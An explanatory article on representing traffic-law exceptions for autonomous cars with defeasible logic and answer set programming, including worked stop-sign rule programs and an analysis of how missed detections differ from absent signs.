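A weighted vote can help a system decide whether an object is a stop sign, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a driver must obey the sign. When a police officer waves traffic past a stop sign, the officer's signal takes priority because the law ranks it above the sign, no matter how clearly the sign is visible. Defeasible logic can represent this kind of ranking directly.

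### How defeasible logic reaches a conclusion

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, describe the standard version of the logic. A program has five parts:

- Facts are statements that the program treats as indisputable.
- Strict rules, written with the arrow →, always give their conclusion when their conditions hold.
- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, give their conclusion unless contrary information blocks it.
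- Blocking rules, written with ⇝, can prevent a conclusion but never establish one. Logicians call them defeaters, a word that philosophers use more broadly for any information that blocks a conclusion.
- The superiority relation lists which rule wins when two conflict. For example, `r6 > r3` means that rule r6 beats rule r3.

In this notation the conditions stand to the left of the arrow and the conclusion to the right. The sign ¬ means "not". To prove a statement such as `must_stop`, the program works through four steps:

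1. If the facts and strict rules alone prove `must_stop`, accept it and finish.
2. If they prove the opposite, `¬must_stop`, give up.
3. Find a strict or defeasible rule for `must_stop` whose conditions the program has already proved. If there is none, give up.
4. Check every rule for the opposite, including blocking rules. Each one must either have a condition that the program has shown to be unprovable, or lose to a higher-ranked rule for `must_stop` whose own conditions hold.

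One rule can support stopping in step 3 while a different, higher-ranked rule overrides the objection in step 4. If two rules conflict and neither ranks above the other, step 4 fails for both, and the program proves neither `must_stop` nor its opposite.

The calculation is fast enough for large sets of rules. Di Florio and colleagues cite a proof that the time needed to reach every conclusion grows polynomially with the size of the program, so doubling the program multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor.

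### Two related methods

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a program draw a conclusion as long as that conclusion is consistent with everything else the program accepts. For example, one default might conclude that a car must stop if there is a stop sign and nothing contradicts a duty to stop. Another might conclude that the car has no duty to stop when an officer waves traffic on. If both apply, the logic gives two acceptable sets of conclusions, one with the duty and one without. The designer can remove the unwanted set by letting the first default apply only when it is consistent to assume that no officer is waving traffic on.

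*An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) combines defaults with a logic of permission and prohibition. In its motivating example, a car reaches roadworks where new signs change the minimum and maximum speeds, so the car has to replace some of the norms it was following.

Answer set programming puts the exception inside the general rule:

`must_stop ← stop_sign, not exempt`

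`exempt ← officer_waves_on`

Here "not" means that the program cannot show that the statement is true. A solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit all the rules. It may find one, several or none, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially. The AUTO-DISCERN prototype uses this style for its default rules and exceptions. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke mention another project that used it for right of way at junctions without signals.

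All three methods can express "stop unless an officer waves you on". Defeasible logic has the advantage of keeping the ranking of rules in a separate, visible list. An engineer can add an exception to an exception by writing one rule and one entry in the list, without editing existing rules.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a conclusion. One is to rebut it, which means giving a reason to believe it is false. For example, you might conclude that an object is red because it looks red, and then a reliable witness tells you that it is white.

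Suppose instead that you learn a red lamp is shining on the object. A white object would look red under the lamp too, so the object's appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour. The lamp undercuts your conclusion by breaking the link between the evidence and what you inferred from it, but it is no reason to think the object isn't red.

An officer who waves traffic through rebuts the duty to stop, because the sign is real and normally binding but the officer's signal is a reason to do the opposite. A billboard frame around a red octagon undercuts the inference that the octagon is a stop sign. Advertisements can show anything, so the octagon is no longer evidence of a stop sign, though a real one may still stand at the same junction.

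The difference matters when the car has other evidence, such as a map that also records a stop sign at the junction. If the software treats the billboard as proof that there is no stop sign, the billboard contradicts the map, but if it treats the billboard as an undercutter, the map's evidence remains as strong as before.

Defeasible logic only approximates this. The natural encoding is a blocking rule:

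`on_billboard ⇝ ¬stop_sign`

This rule counts against `stop_sign` however the program derives it, so it also blocks a rule that derives `stop_sign` from the map. To keep the map's evidence, the designer has to rank the map rule above the blocking rule.

Pollock's lamp also shows a weakness in the usual pipeline. Once a colour score passes the threshold, the software records `red` as a fact, and in defeasible logic no rule can override a fact. To allow for coloured light, a designer must instead record the weaker fact `looks_red`, then add a defeasible rule from `looks_red` to `red` and a rule that blocks this inference under a red lamp. The same applies to any attribute the camera might misjudge for a known reason.

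### Six rules and three scenes

The following program concerns one car and one stop sign:

`r1: octagon, red, wording_stop ⇒ stop_sign`

`r2: stop_sign, ahead ⇒ sign_binds`

`r3: sign_binds ⇒ must_stop`

`r4: except_right_plate, turning_right ⇒ ¬sign_binds`

`r5: crew_cover ⇒ ¬sign_binds`

`r6: officer_waves_on ⇒ ¬must_stop`

The superiority relation has three entries: `r4 > r2`, `r5 > r2` and `r6 > r3`.

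The statement `sign_binds` stands for applicability. Rules r4 and r5 oppose that statement, so they undercut the argument from the sign to the duty. Rule r6 opposes the duty itself, so it rebuts it. (Di Florio and colleagues use "undercut" for an attack on any earlier step of an argument, which also fits r4 and r5.)

With an ordinary sign, the facts are `octagon`, `red`, `wording_stop` and `ahead`. Rule r1 proves `stop_sign`, r2 proves `sign_binds` and r3 proves `must_stop`. Each of the other three rules has an unmet condition.

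In the first scene, the sign has an "except right turn" plate and the car is turning right. This adds two facts, `except_right_plate` and `turning_right`. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Rule r1 proves `stop_sign`, since no rule opposes it.
2. Rule r2 now supports `sign_binds`, but r4 opposes it and ranks higher. The program cannot prove `sign_binds`.
3. Rule r4 supports `¬sign_binds`. Rule r2 opposes it but ranks lower, so the program proves `¬sign_binds`.
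4. Only r3 could prove `must_stop`, and its condition has failed. The program does not prove `must_stop`.

If the route goes straight on, `turning_right` is missing, r4 does not apply, and the car must stop.

In the second scene, a road crew has tied a bag over the sign. The bag hides the octagon and the lettering, so suppose that the car's map supplies `stop_sign` as a fact. Rule r2 supports `sign_binds`, but r5 opposes it and takes priority, so the car has no duty to stop, as with the plate. If snow covers the sign instead, `crew_cover` is missing and the car must stop. The rules handle both cases correctly only if the car's perception system can tell a bag from snow.

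In the third scene, the sign is fully visible and an officer waves the car on. The program proves `stop_sign` and `sign_binds` as usual. Rule r3 then supports `must_stop`, and r6 supports `¬must_stop`. Because r6 ranks higher, the program proves that the car need not stop. Without the entry `r6 > r3`, it would prove neither `must_stop` nor `¬must_stop`.

| Scene | `stop_sign` | `sign_binds` | `must_stop` |
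|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Plate, car turning right | Proved | Opposite proved | Not proved |
| Plate, car going straight on | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Crew's bag over the sign | Fact from the map | Opposite proved | Not proved |
| Snow over the sign | Fact from the map | Proved | Proved |
| Officer waves the car on | Proved | Proved | Opposite proved |

The last column distinguishes "not proved" from "opposite proved", and another rule shows why:

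`r7: pedestrian_crossing ⇒ must_stop`

When the plate or the bag makes the sign inapplicable, r7 still requires the car to stop for a pedestrian, because no rule conflicts with it. In the officer case, r7 conflicts with r6, so the program proves neither `must_stop` nor `¬must_stop` until the designer adds `r7 > r6`. If r4 had concluded `¬must_stop` directly, it would have conflicted with r7 in the same way whenever a car turned right towards a pedestrian. Separating whether the sign applies from whether the car must stop therefore leaves the designer fewer conflicts to rank.

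### Which missing fact could change the answer?

Di Florio and colleagues call an explanation stable if no further facts could overturn it. In their example from financial law, a credit licence permits someone to engage in credit activities, but insolvency leads to a ban that outranks the licence. An explanation based on insolvency is stable, while one based on the licence is not, because evidence of insolvency could still turn up.

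At an ordinary stop sign, the explanation for `must_stop` is unstable because an officer, a crew's bag, or a plate combined with a right turn would defeat it. In the six-rule program, the officer's signal gives a stable explanation for not stopping. After the designer adds r7 and ranks it above r6, that explanation becomes unstable because a pedestrian could overturn it.

Engineers could use this to decide what a car should look for before it acts. If only a pedestrian could reverse the decision to drive on, the car should check the crossing again. Di Florio and colleagues show that checking stability is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large program. But the six rules use only eight basic facts, so a computer can try all 256 combinations almost instantly.

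### Where the ranking comes from

A designer does not have to invent the entry `r6 > r3`. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, finds much of the ranking already written into Dutch law:

- instructions from authorised officials take priority over signs and rules;
- signs take priority over general rules;
- temporary signs take priority over permanent ones;
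- traffic lights take priority over signs about giving way.

Two general legal principles settle further conflicts. A specific rule overrides a general one, and a higher law overrides a lower one. In Prakken's example of a conflict, an officer's order to stop a car on a junction overrides the regulation against blocking junctions.

Dutch drivers who carry out special manoeuvres, such as reversing or pulling out of an entrance, must give way to all other traffic. This can conflict with the ordinary priority rules, and neither the regulations nor the general principles established which rule takes precedence. In 2002, the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the rule on special manoeuvres does. A team that maintains a superiority relation therefore has to follow court decisions as well as changes to the regulations.

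Prakken also argues that engineers still need a formal statement of the law when a car learns to drive from examples. They need it to check the car's behaviour, because they cannot tell whether a manoeuvre was lawful without knowing which rule had priority.

### Traffic law as a program

The most direct application of defeasible logic to traffic law concerns overtaking in Queensland. It uses defeasible deontic logic, which adds operators for what a driver must, may and must not do. One rule forbids passing to the right of a long vehicle that displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign and is signalling and turning right, unless passing is safe. The program encodes the prohibition as a general rule and the exception for safe passing as a higher-ranked permission.

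Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) point out that terms such as "clear view" and "safely overtake" are almost impossible for a car to follow without further interpretation. They therefore wrote database queries that turned each vague term into a calculation, such as comparing the gap between two vehicles with a safe distance.

A driving simulator supplied the position and speed of every vehicle every 0.05 seconds, so the program never had to interpret a camera image. The researchers then showed videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres to 32 people, eight of them driving instructors. People agreed with the program about legality in 84 percent of judgements on clear cases and 59 percent on borderline ones. The researchers had designed the borderline cases to be ambiguous, so the 59 percent figure provides little evidence about the program. The 84 percent figure is more informative, but the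 participants understood the rules differently, so some disagreements may have been their mistakes.

The encoding should be useful beyond Queensland, because the stated purpose of the state's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009) is to provide road rules that are substantially uniform with those in the rest of Australia.

Another approach uses an ontology, a structured description of kinds of things and the relations between them. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) describes a car stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture. A continuous line forbids overtaking, but a human driver would wait a while, check that the opposite lane was clear and go round. The paper's rules let the car cross the line if the opposite lane is clear and the car's "driver emotion"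 has changed from relaxed to nervous, which represents having waited long enough.

Their ontology uses a monotonic logic, in which new information can add conclusions but never withdraw them, so the researchers had to split the reasoning into separate time steps. They also listed the illegal moves by hand and assumed that perception had already turned sensor data into symbols. The reasoner solved their two hand-made cases in 389 milliseconds.

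*An ontology-based model for handling rule exceptions in traffic scenes* (Wang, Grabowski and Paschke, 2022), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also addresses exceptions that the regulations do not state explicitly. Its input is "perceived data", which could mean live camera output or objects that people had labelled in recordings.

Manas and Paschke added exceptions to German traffic rules in metric temporal logic, which can state when something must hold and for how long. Their main example is a car waiting at a red light with an emergency vehicle behind it. In simplified form, the rule is:

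`always: (at junction and light red) → (stopped before line) or (emergency vehicle behind and line crossed)`

The part before "or" is the general rule, and the part added after it is the exception. The researchers tested this exception and one other, stopping on green for a pedestrian. They used two scenario files for each, one in which the car followed the exception and one in which they had manually changed the car's position so that it did not. They assumed that the system had correctly detected the exceptional situation. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds, which they say may be too slow for use while driving.

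The formula permits the car to make way but does not require it to. In the paper's example of a violation, the car stays behind the line and the emergency vehicle hits it, yet the car is still "stopped before line", which satisfies the formula. To make the exception a duty, the rule would have to remove the option of staying stopped before the line when an emergency vehicle is behind. The six-rule program has a similar limit, since an officer's wave removes the duty to stop without creating a duty to go.

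Two projects have encoded parts of the UK Highway Code. In one, described in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Collenette, Dennis and Fisher wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. A car sends the program its beliefs and intentions, and the program returns actions labelled "must" or "should". The researchers noticed the same hierarchy as in Dutch law, with human direction first, then temporary signs, permanent signs and everyday rules. They did not build this hierarchy into the program, and the program does not check whether its recommendations conflict.

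A rule in this program applies whenever the car holds all the beliefs that the rule lists, so a new belief can add recommendations but not remove any. If a car at a stop sign comes to believe an officer is waving it on, the recommendation to stop stays on the list. Switching from the "standard" to the "emergency" context selects different rules, but an officer directing ordinary traffic is not an emergency. The researchers leave the final choice to the car, and choosing is harder if the recommendations to stop and to go are both labelled "must".

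*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes the Highway Code's rules on junctions, including the one for stop signs, in a restricted form of English that software translates into Prolog, so that people and cars can use the same text. In the paper's simulation, some programs detect and record violations, and others later determine whether an exception excused the driver.

| Work | Rules encoded | Facts used in the test |
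|---|---|---|
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | Queensland overtaking rules | Driving simulator |
| Morignot and Nashashibi | Passing an obstacle illegally | Written by hand |
| Wang, Grabowski and Paschke | Exceptions in traffic scenes | Described as "perceived data" |
| Manas and Paschke | Red light and pedestrian exceptions | Scenario files, some altered by hand |
| Collenette and colleagues | UK Highway Code | Simulated cars |
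| Sartor and colleagues | UK junction rules | Simulation with sensor readings assumed correct |

None of these tests used real camera output, except possibly the test of the Fraunhofer ontology. They show that people can write traffic law and its exceptions as programs, but not how often those programs would give the right answer when signs are missed or misread in the ways described earlier.

### Plates with conditions

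Small plates create exceptions on ordinary roads every day. A speed limit may apply only at night, only when the road is wet, or only to lorries. For a limit of 80 km/h in the wet, two rules are enough:

`p1: limit_sign_80 ⇒ limit_80`

`p2: wet_plate, road_dry ⇒ ¬limit_80`

Rule p2 ranks above p1. If the camera misses the plate, nothing overrides p1, so the car applies the limit on a dry road. Missing a plate that restricts a sign always makes the sign apply more widely than it should.

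After reading the plate, the vehicle must determine whether the condition on it applies. A night-time limit requires a clock set to local time, and a weekday limit may require a list of public holidays. A lorry limit requires the vehicle's legal category, which the manufacturer can store. A wet-road limit is harder to apply because a windscreen rain sensor detects falling drops, and the road can stay wet long after the rain has stopped.

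Under Dutch law, the lowest limit applies when several maximum speeds conflict. The software must discard the limits that do not apply to its vehicle before choosing the lowest. Suppose a road has a general limit of 100 km/h and a limit of 80 km/h that a plate restricts to lorries. If the software picks the lowest number before checking the plate, an ordinary car slows to 80 km/h.

Speed-limit displays in production cars could provide evidence on whether a car can tell when a sign applies, but neither the rooftop tests nor the Qualcomm miss rate described earlier covers this. A useful test would be to drive the same car past the same sign and plate twice, once when the plate's condition held and once when it did not. A car that ignores plates would display the same limit both times. A single drive in wet weather could not distinguish such a car from one that applies the plate correctly.

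### Exceptions that nobody listed

The main objection to all these programs is that nobody can write down every exception in advance, a difficulty AI researchers call the qualification problem. For example, a stop sign may have fallen from a truck, or a film crew may have put it up for a scene. Prakken lists unforeseen exceptions, which follow from a rule's purpose instead of its wording, among the standard difficulties in applying law by computer.

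Ranking the rules adds work, because twenty rules that could all conflict with one another form 190 pairs. The right order can also depend on circumstances. Behind the unloading truck, the rule against crossing the continuous line should take priority for the first few seconds, but perhaps not after ten minutes.

The ranking problem may be smaller than it looks. Manas and colleagues describe rulebooks, which place rules on levels of importance, so that avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the centre of the lane. Twenty rules then need 20 placements instead of 190 decisions about pairs of rules. Rules can include changing circumstances as conditions, as with the "nervous" car, although someone still has to decide how long the car should wait. Prakken considers the technical problem of reasoning with conflicting rules essentially solved, and he expects existing priority rules to handle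 most conflicts in traffic law. These arguments are persuasive for conflicts between written rules, but they do not help with exceptions that nobody has written down.

A general clause can cover some of those cases. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. Prakken treats it as an implicit exception to all the specific rules, so a driver should not follow a sign when doing so would cause danger. A program could include this as one high-ranking rule, but it would then have the difficult task of recognising danger in situations its designers did not foresee.

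Even a complete list could differ from what lawyers mean by the rules. Westhofen and colleagues, who tried to formalise part of German traffic law, use the term "congruence problem" for the difficulty of giving a rule the same meaning in law and in software (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2022).

Supporters of rules answer, as Kothawade and colleagues did, that learning from examples has the same weakness. Grabowski and Wang, in *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*, call learning every possible traffic situation "almost not feasible". With rules, engineers can at least add a missing exception as soon as they notice it, but neither method helps the first car to encounter it.

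Language models offer another way to avoid a fixed list. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene and uses a language model to interpret them for the planner. The system could find written exceptions that the engineers forgot to encode. If no law states an exception, the model would have to infer it from the purpose of the rule.

If the rules omit an exception to the duty to stop at a stop sign, the car stops unnecessarily, which usually does little harm. At a green light, the general rule is to go, so omitting an exception for a pedestrian could be fatal. Designers can therefore make the more cautious action the default and list the cases in which the car may do otherwise.

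Driving too cautiously can also break the law. Prakken describes a Google car that police in California stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety, and a queue had formed behind it. Under Dutch law, he writes, driving this way would have broken Article 5, the same clause that excuses drivers from following a rule when doing so would cause danger.

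## Telling "not there" from "not seen"

When a camera detects no stop sign at a junction, there may be no sign, or a truck may be blocking the view. The rules described so far give the same result in both cases because they depend only on whether the fact `stop_sign` is present.

### Failure to find a proof

Databases have long treated missing entries as false, which Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the closed-world assumption. If a program cannot prove a simple statement from its data, it assumes that the statement is false. Similarly, a traveller who finds no flight from Oslo to Lima in an airline's timetable can conclude that the airline does not fly that route. Under the open-world assumption, a program accepts only what it can prove, so a statement missing from its data could be true or false.

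The assumption saves people from listing everything that is false. In a wiring example from *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a user tells a program only which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken. The program assumes the other switches are down and the other breakers are working.

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a rule of inference that lets a program conclude "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. Clark showed that these conclusions follow from a "completed" version of the database, in which each definition covers every case. In a car, for example, the rule `stop_sign ← detected` means that a detection is enough to establish a stop sign. In the completed version, there is a stop sign if and only if the camera has detected one. A program that uses negation as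 failure behaves as if this were true, even though engineers know it isn't.

A flight missing from an airline's timetable can safely be assumed not to exist, because the airline that writes the timetable also decides which flights exist. This closed-world assumption isn't safe for road signs detected by a camera, which can miss signs that are there.

The AUTO-DISCERN prototype applies negation as failure to its exceptions. Under the rules that Kothawade and colleagues published, a car with a reason to accelerate may do so unless the program can derive that it is above the speed limit, that something is close ahead in its lane, or that there is a red light. If the camera misses a red light, the program cannot derive that there is one, so the light does not block acceleration. The program's explanations for lane changes accurately include the phrase "there is no evidence that". An engineer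 can tell from this wording that the program has not confirmed the absence of a hazard, but the car still changes lane.

A safeguard in the same paper has a similar gap. In case a speed limit of 35 is misread as 85, a rule sets the maximum speed to the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable speed for the area. The rule needs a posted limit as input, so it gives no maximum when the camera misses the sign altogether.

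### One rule with two negations

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second negation to logic programs because the existing one could not deal directly with incomplete information. The existing `not p` means only that the program cannot derive p, while the new `¬p` means that it has derived that p is false. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, illustrates the difference with an election among five candidates. Two have won, two have lost, and the fifth's result is still undecided, so the program contains neither `elected(e)` nor `¬elected(e)` for that candidate.

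The standard example of why this matters for safety comes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Someone at a railway crossing should cross if no train is approaching. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* writes the rule with each negation and prefers `¬` here, because with `not` the person walks whenever they have failed to notice a train. The same choice arises at a road junction:

`drive_on ← at_junction, not stop_sign`

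`drive_on ← at_junction, ¬stop_sign`

The two versions differ only when the program has no information about the sign.

| What the program has derived | Rule with `not` | Rule with `¬` |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_sign` | Does not permit driving on | Does not permit driving on |
| Neither `stop_sign` nor `¬stop_sign` | Permits driving on | Does not permit driving on |
| `¬stop_sign` | Permits driving on | Permits driving on |

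A single added line can remove this protection. Gomez Alvarez's lecture slides, *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*, show this with small programs about the railway crossing. With only the rule `cross ← ¬train`, the program derives nothing. Adding `¬train ← not train` makes it derive `cross`, because the new line treats a failure to find a train as proof that there is none. In a large driving program, an engineer might add such a line to stop the car from hesitating at every junction, which would make the careful rule behave exactly like the careless one.

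### The cost depends on what is missing

A missing fact does not always make a car less careful. The table below applies the rules for an ordinary junction with exceptions to cases where the perception system has missed one thing.

| What perception missed | What the car does | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Drives on without stopping | Possible collision |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Drives on without stopping | Possible collision |
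| "Except right turn" plate, car turning right | Stops when it need not | Short delay |
| Road crew's bag over a sign that is on the map | Stops when it need not | Short delay |
| Officer waving the car past a stop sign | Obeys the sign instead of the officer | Delay, possibly a blocked junction |
| Officer ordering the car to stop at a green light | Obeys the light instead of the officer | Possible collision |

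If the car misses an exception to the duty to stop, at worst it stops unnecessarily, just as it would if the exception had been left out of the rules. Missing a reason to stop is more serious because the car may drive on when it should stop. A designer can therefore choose the type of negation separately for each fact. Negation as failure, which treats a fact as false when it can't be shown to be true, is tolerable for the plate that states an exception but dangerous for the sign itself.

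Officers fit neither pattern, because an officer can order a car to stop or to go. The Florida Senate's *Obedience to and required traffic control devices* requires drivers to obey traffic signs "unless otherwise directed by a police officer". A car that fails to detect the officer therefore follows a rule that no longer applies, and no single default makes that mistake harmless.

### What a missing detection is worth

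Suppose a car approaches 1,000 junctions and 300 of them have a stop sign on its side. Its detector finds 95 percent of signs in clear view and never reports a sign that is not there. With a clear view at every junction, it finds 285 signs and misses 15. It also correctly reports nothing at the 700 junctions without a sign, which makes 715 junctions with no detection. The chance of a sign at one of these is:

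`15 / 715 ≈ 2%`

Now suppose that something partly blocks the view at every junction, so the detector finds only 40 percent of the signs. It finds 120 and misses 180, and there are 880 junctions with no detection:

`180 / 880 ≈ 20%`

The program has the same facts whether the view is clear or blocked, because `stop_sign` is absent in both cases. But assuming there is no sign is about ten times as likely to be wrong when the view is blocked. To tell the cases apart, the system must represent which areas it can see, as well as what it has detected.

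The general formula uses the prior chance of a sign, p, and the share of signs that the detector finds in the current conditions, d:

`chance of a sign after no detection = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)`

| Prior chance of a sign | Clear view, 95% found | Partly blocked view, 40% found | Nothing visible, 0% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, such as between junctions | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 30%, as in the example | 2% | 20% | 30% |
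| 90%, such as where a map shows a sign | 31% | 84% | 90% |

When nothing is visible, the detector provides no evidence, so the chance that a sign is there does not change. If a reliable map shows a sign, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that the sign is there when the detector has a clear view and reports nothing. If the detector also reported a sign at 5 percent of the junctions without one, the results would change only slightly, to 2.2 and 21 percent.

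If a car failed to detect a sign in ten images of a partly blocked view, and those failures were independent, the chance that a sign is there would fall from 30 percent to 0.3 percent. But successive images usually share the same obstruction, so the true chance may stay close to 20 percent.

### A third value for "unknown"

The simplest remedy is to give "unknown" its own name, so that other rules can refer to it:

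`sign_unknown ← not stop_sign, not ¬stop_sign`

This prevents the program from treating an unseen sign as absent, but designers then have to decide what each rule should do when a fact is unknown. "Unknown" also covers both a sign with a 20 percent chance of being there and one with an 84 percent chance, although a sensible driver would treat them differently.

Answer set programming offers a way to reason through the possibilities. If the view is blocked, two more rules can make the program consider both:

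`stop_sign ← view_blocked, not ¬stop_sign`

`¬stop_sign ← view_blocked, not stop_sign`

The solver then returns two answer sets, one with a stop sign and one without. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* distinguishes cautious reasoning, which accepts only what holds in every answer set, from brave reasoning, which accepts anything that holds in at least one. Either can be the safer choice for a car, depending on the conclusion. The car should drive on only if permission to do so holds in every answer set, but it should take a duty to stop seriously if that duty holds in any of them. This requires more computation, since ten independent unknowns can produce 1,024 answer sets.

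Using `¬` also creates a new way for the program to fail. Suppose a map supplies `stop_sign` for a junction where the council has since removed the sign, and the camera, with a clear view, supplies `¬stop_sign`. As Lifschitz explains, the solver clingo discards any answer that contains both a statement and its `¬` opposite. Here that leaves no answer, so the car loses every conclusion the program would have drawn, even unrelated ones such as the duty to stop for a pedestrian.

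A designer can avoid this by turning the map's evidence into a default:

`stop_sign ← on_map, not ¬stop_sign`

The program now assumes that a stop sign on the map is present unless it has established that there is none. It can therefore correct an outdated map when it has a clear view, but it still follows the map when its view is blocked.

### Visibility as a condition

Before the camera can correct the map, the program needs some basis for deriving `¬stop_sign`. Lifschitz gives a general form for closed-world rules, in which one part of the rule describes where the assumption applies. For a stop sign, that can be the part of the roadside that the car can see:

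`¬stop_sign ← view_clear, not detected`

If the view is clear and no sign is detected, the program concludes that there is no sign. When the view is blocked, this rule does not apply, and whether there is a sign remains unknown. The program still uses the closed-world assumption, but only where the data are nearly complete.

The weak point is `view_clear`. If a designer defines it as `view_clear ← not view_blocked`, a truck that the camera fails to detect counts as a clear view, and the system again mistakes "not seen" for "not there", this time about the truck instead of the sign. The system needs positive evidence of a clear view, such as laser readings from the ground behind where a sign would stand. Leaves are harder to handle than trucks because an overgrown sign can look like an ordinary hedge, so the car may have a clear view of the hedge and still fail to detect the sign inside it.

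The rule also increases the number of junctions where the program cannot determine whether there is a sign. Suppose the view is clear at 800 of the 1,000 junctions and partly blocked at 200, with stop signs at 30 percent of each. A program that always treats no detection as no sign drives past 48 signs, 12 in clear view and 36 in blocked views. With the visibility condition, it drives past only the 12 in clear view, but it is undecided at 176 junctions, 36 with a sign and 140 without.

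That is about four false alarms for every hidden sign, which may be acceptable if the car only slows a little. If only 1 percent of places had a sign, the ratio would rise to 165 to one. A car that treated every hedge and parked van as if it might hide a sign would be slow and unpredictable to the drivers behind it, so designers need to restrict the check to places where a sign is reasonably likely, such as junctions.

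### Probabilities in the rules

Probabilistic logic keeps the difference between 2, 20 and 84 percent by attaching a number to each fact and calculating the probability of each conclusion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden stop sign and a 90 percent chance that it would apply to the car. There is also an independent 5 percent chance of a pedestrian on the crossing. The chance that the car has at least one reason to stop is:

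`1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.90) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 22%`

The systems that Manginas and colleagues verify already pass probabilities to their rules. But those probabilities come from a network's scores, and a sign that the detector misses has no bounding box and so no score. The designer has to add a separate fact for an undetected sign and calculate its probability from the prior and the visibility.

Those inputs are hard to measure. If the detector finds 10 percent of the signs in a blocked view instead of 40 percent, the chance of a hidden sign rises from 20 to 28 percent. If it finds 40 percent but the prior is 50 percent instead of 30, the chance is 38 percent. Detection rates also change with distance, light and the kind of obstruction, so a single rate for blocked views is a rough average. The car also needs a way to choose an action based on the probability.

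### Measuring a network's uncertainty

Another source of doubt is the neural network itself. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their traffic-light network could output only that a red light required the car to stop or that none did. It had no output for "cannot tell", so a missed red light counted as permission to go.

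Across eight recordings, this network recognised a red light in 5 to 41 percent of the cases where one applied to the car. If a detector finds only 5 percent of red lights, its failure to report one is almost no evidence that none is there. Ignoring false alarms, that failure would lower a 30 percent chance of a red light only to 29 percent.

The researchers then trained networks to output an amount of evidence for each class as well as a probability. The lack of evidence is:

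`lack of evidence = number of classes / total evidence`

If there are only two classes and each has an evidence score of 9, the network gives both a probability of 0.5, and the lack of evidence is 2/18, or 0.11. If each has a score of 1, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the lack of evidence is 2/2, or 1. The measure can therefore distinguish strong but conflicting evidence from hardly any evidence.

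Kimbrell and colleagues used this measure to decide when a set of common-sense rules should check the network's output. They placed animals, which were absent from the network's training data, on the road. The network alone detected none of them. With the rules, the system detected 29 percent of the cases in one simulated town and 33 percent in another, without false alarms. The researchers attribute the misses to the uncertainty measure, which did not always trigger the rules. The percentages are rough because there were few cases with animals, but they suggest that a network can fail to recognise something even when its measured uncertainty is low.

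A different measure, based on how low the network's highest probability was, worked better for traffic lights. In four recordings, the share of red lights missed fell from 21–58 percent to 1–23 percent. But the researchers set the threshold for doubt using the average over each whole dataset, which a car in traffic would not have in advance. They had also added noise to the detector, so the errors may have been easier to flag than those caused by a truck or a branch blocking the view.

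### Signs that a driver could not read

Traffic codes in the United States also distinguish between a sign that exists and one that a driver could see. Under the Florida Senate's text, the authorities cannot enforce a provision that requires a sign if, at the time and place of the alleged violation, the sign was out of position or not "sufficiently legible to be seen by an ordinarily observant person". New York's code, as published by FindLaw, and Nevada's, in Public.Law's *Obedience to devices for control of traffic*, have the same test. The Redmond Municipal Code's *Effect of absence of signs and signals* (1963) goes slightly further, requiring that a person of ordinary understanding be able to understand the sign as well as see it.

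These provisions protect a driver from a penalty, but they don't permit the driver to cross a junction without care. Under the New York text, sections that don't mention signs apply even where no signs are in place, and Redmond's code has a similar clause. A duty to avoid a pedestrian, for example, doesn't normally depend on a sign. In a claim for damages after a crash, a court would also consider whether the driver had taken reasonable care. Entering a junction at full speed with a blocked view may be careless whether or not a stop sign is hidden there.

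A faithful encoding of the Florida provision would therefore be:

`sign_illegible ⇒ ¬penalty`

If a designer wrote `sign_illegible ⇒ ¬must_stop` instead, the program would turn a defence against a fine into an instruction to drive on.

The test also depends on what a person could see, not on what a detector found. RP2's stickers leave a stop sign legible to people, so these provisions would not help a car that missed one. A sign covered by heavy snow or foliage fits the wording better. It is less clear whether the wording covers a legible sign that a passing truck hides for a few seconds.

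A car may also have information that an ordinary driver lacks. If its map records a stop sign that snow now covers, the sign may still count as illegible under the statute. But a court judging whether the car's operator took reasonable care could ask why the car did not act on the map.

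## Inferring a hidden sign from the rest of the scene

When something blocks the view of a stop sign, road paint and the behaviour of other drivers can still make it more or less likely that the sign is there. Abduction means inferring the hidden state of affairs that best explains such clues. It reasons from the effects of a stop sign back to the sign, the reverse of deduction. Its conclusions are never certain, because something else may have produced the same effects.

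### A sign behind a truck

Suppose a car approaches a crossroads where a parked truck hides the place where its stop sign would stand. The camera can see three clues:

- a thick white stop line across the car's own lane;
- the grey back of an octagon on the far side of the junction, facing the oncoming traffic;
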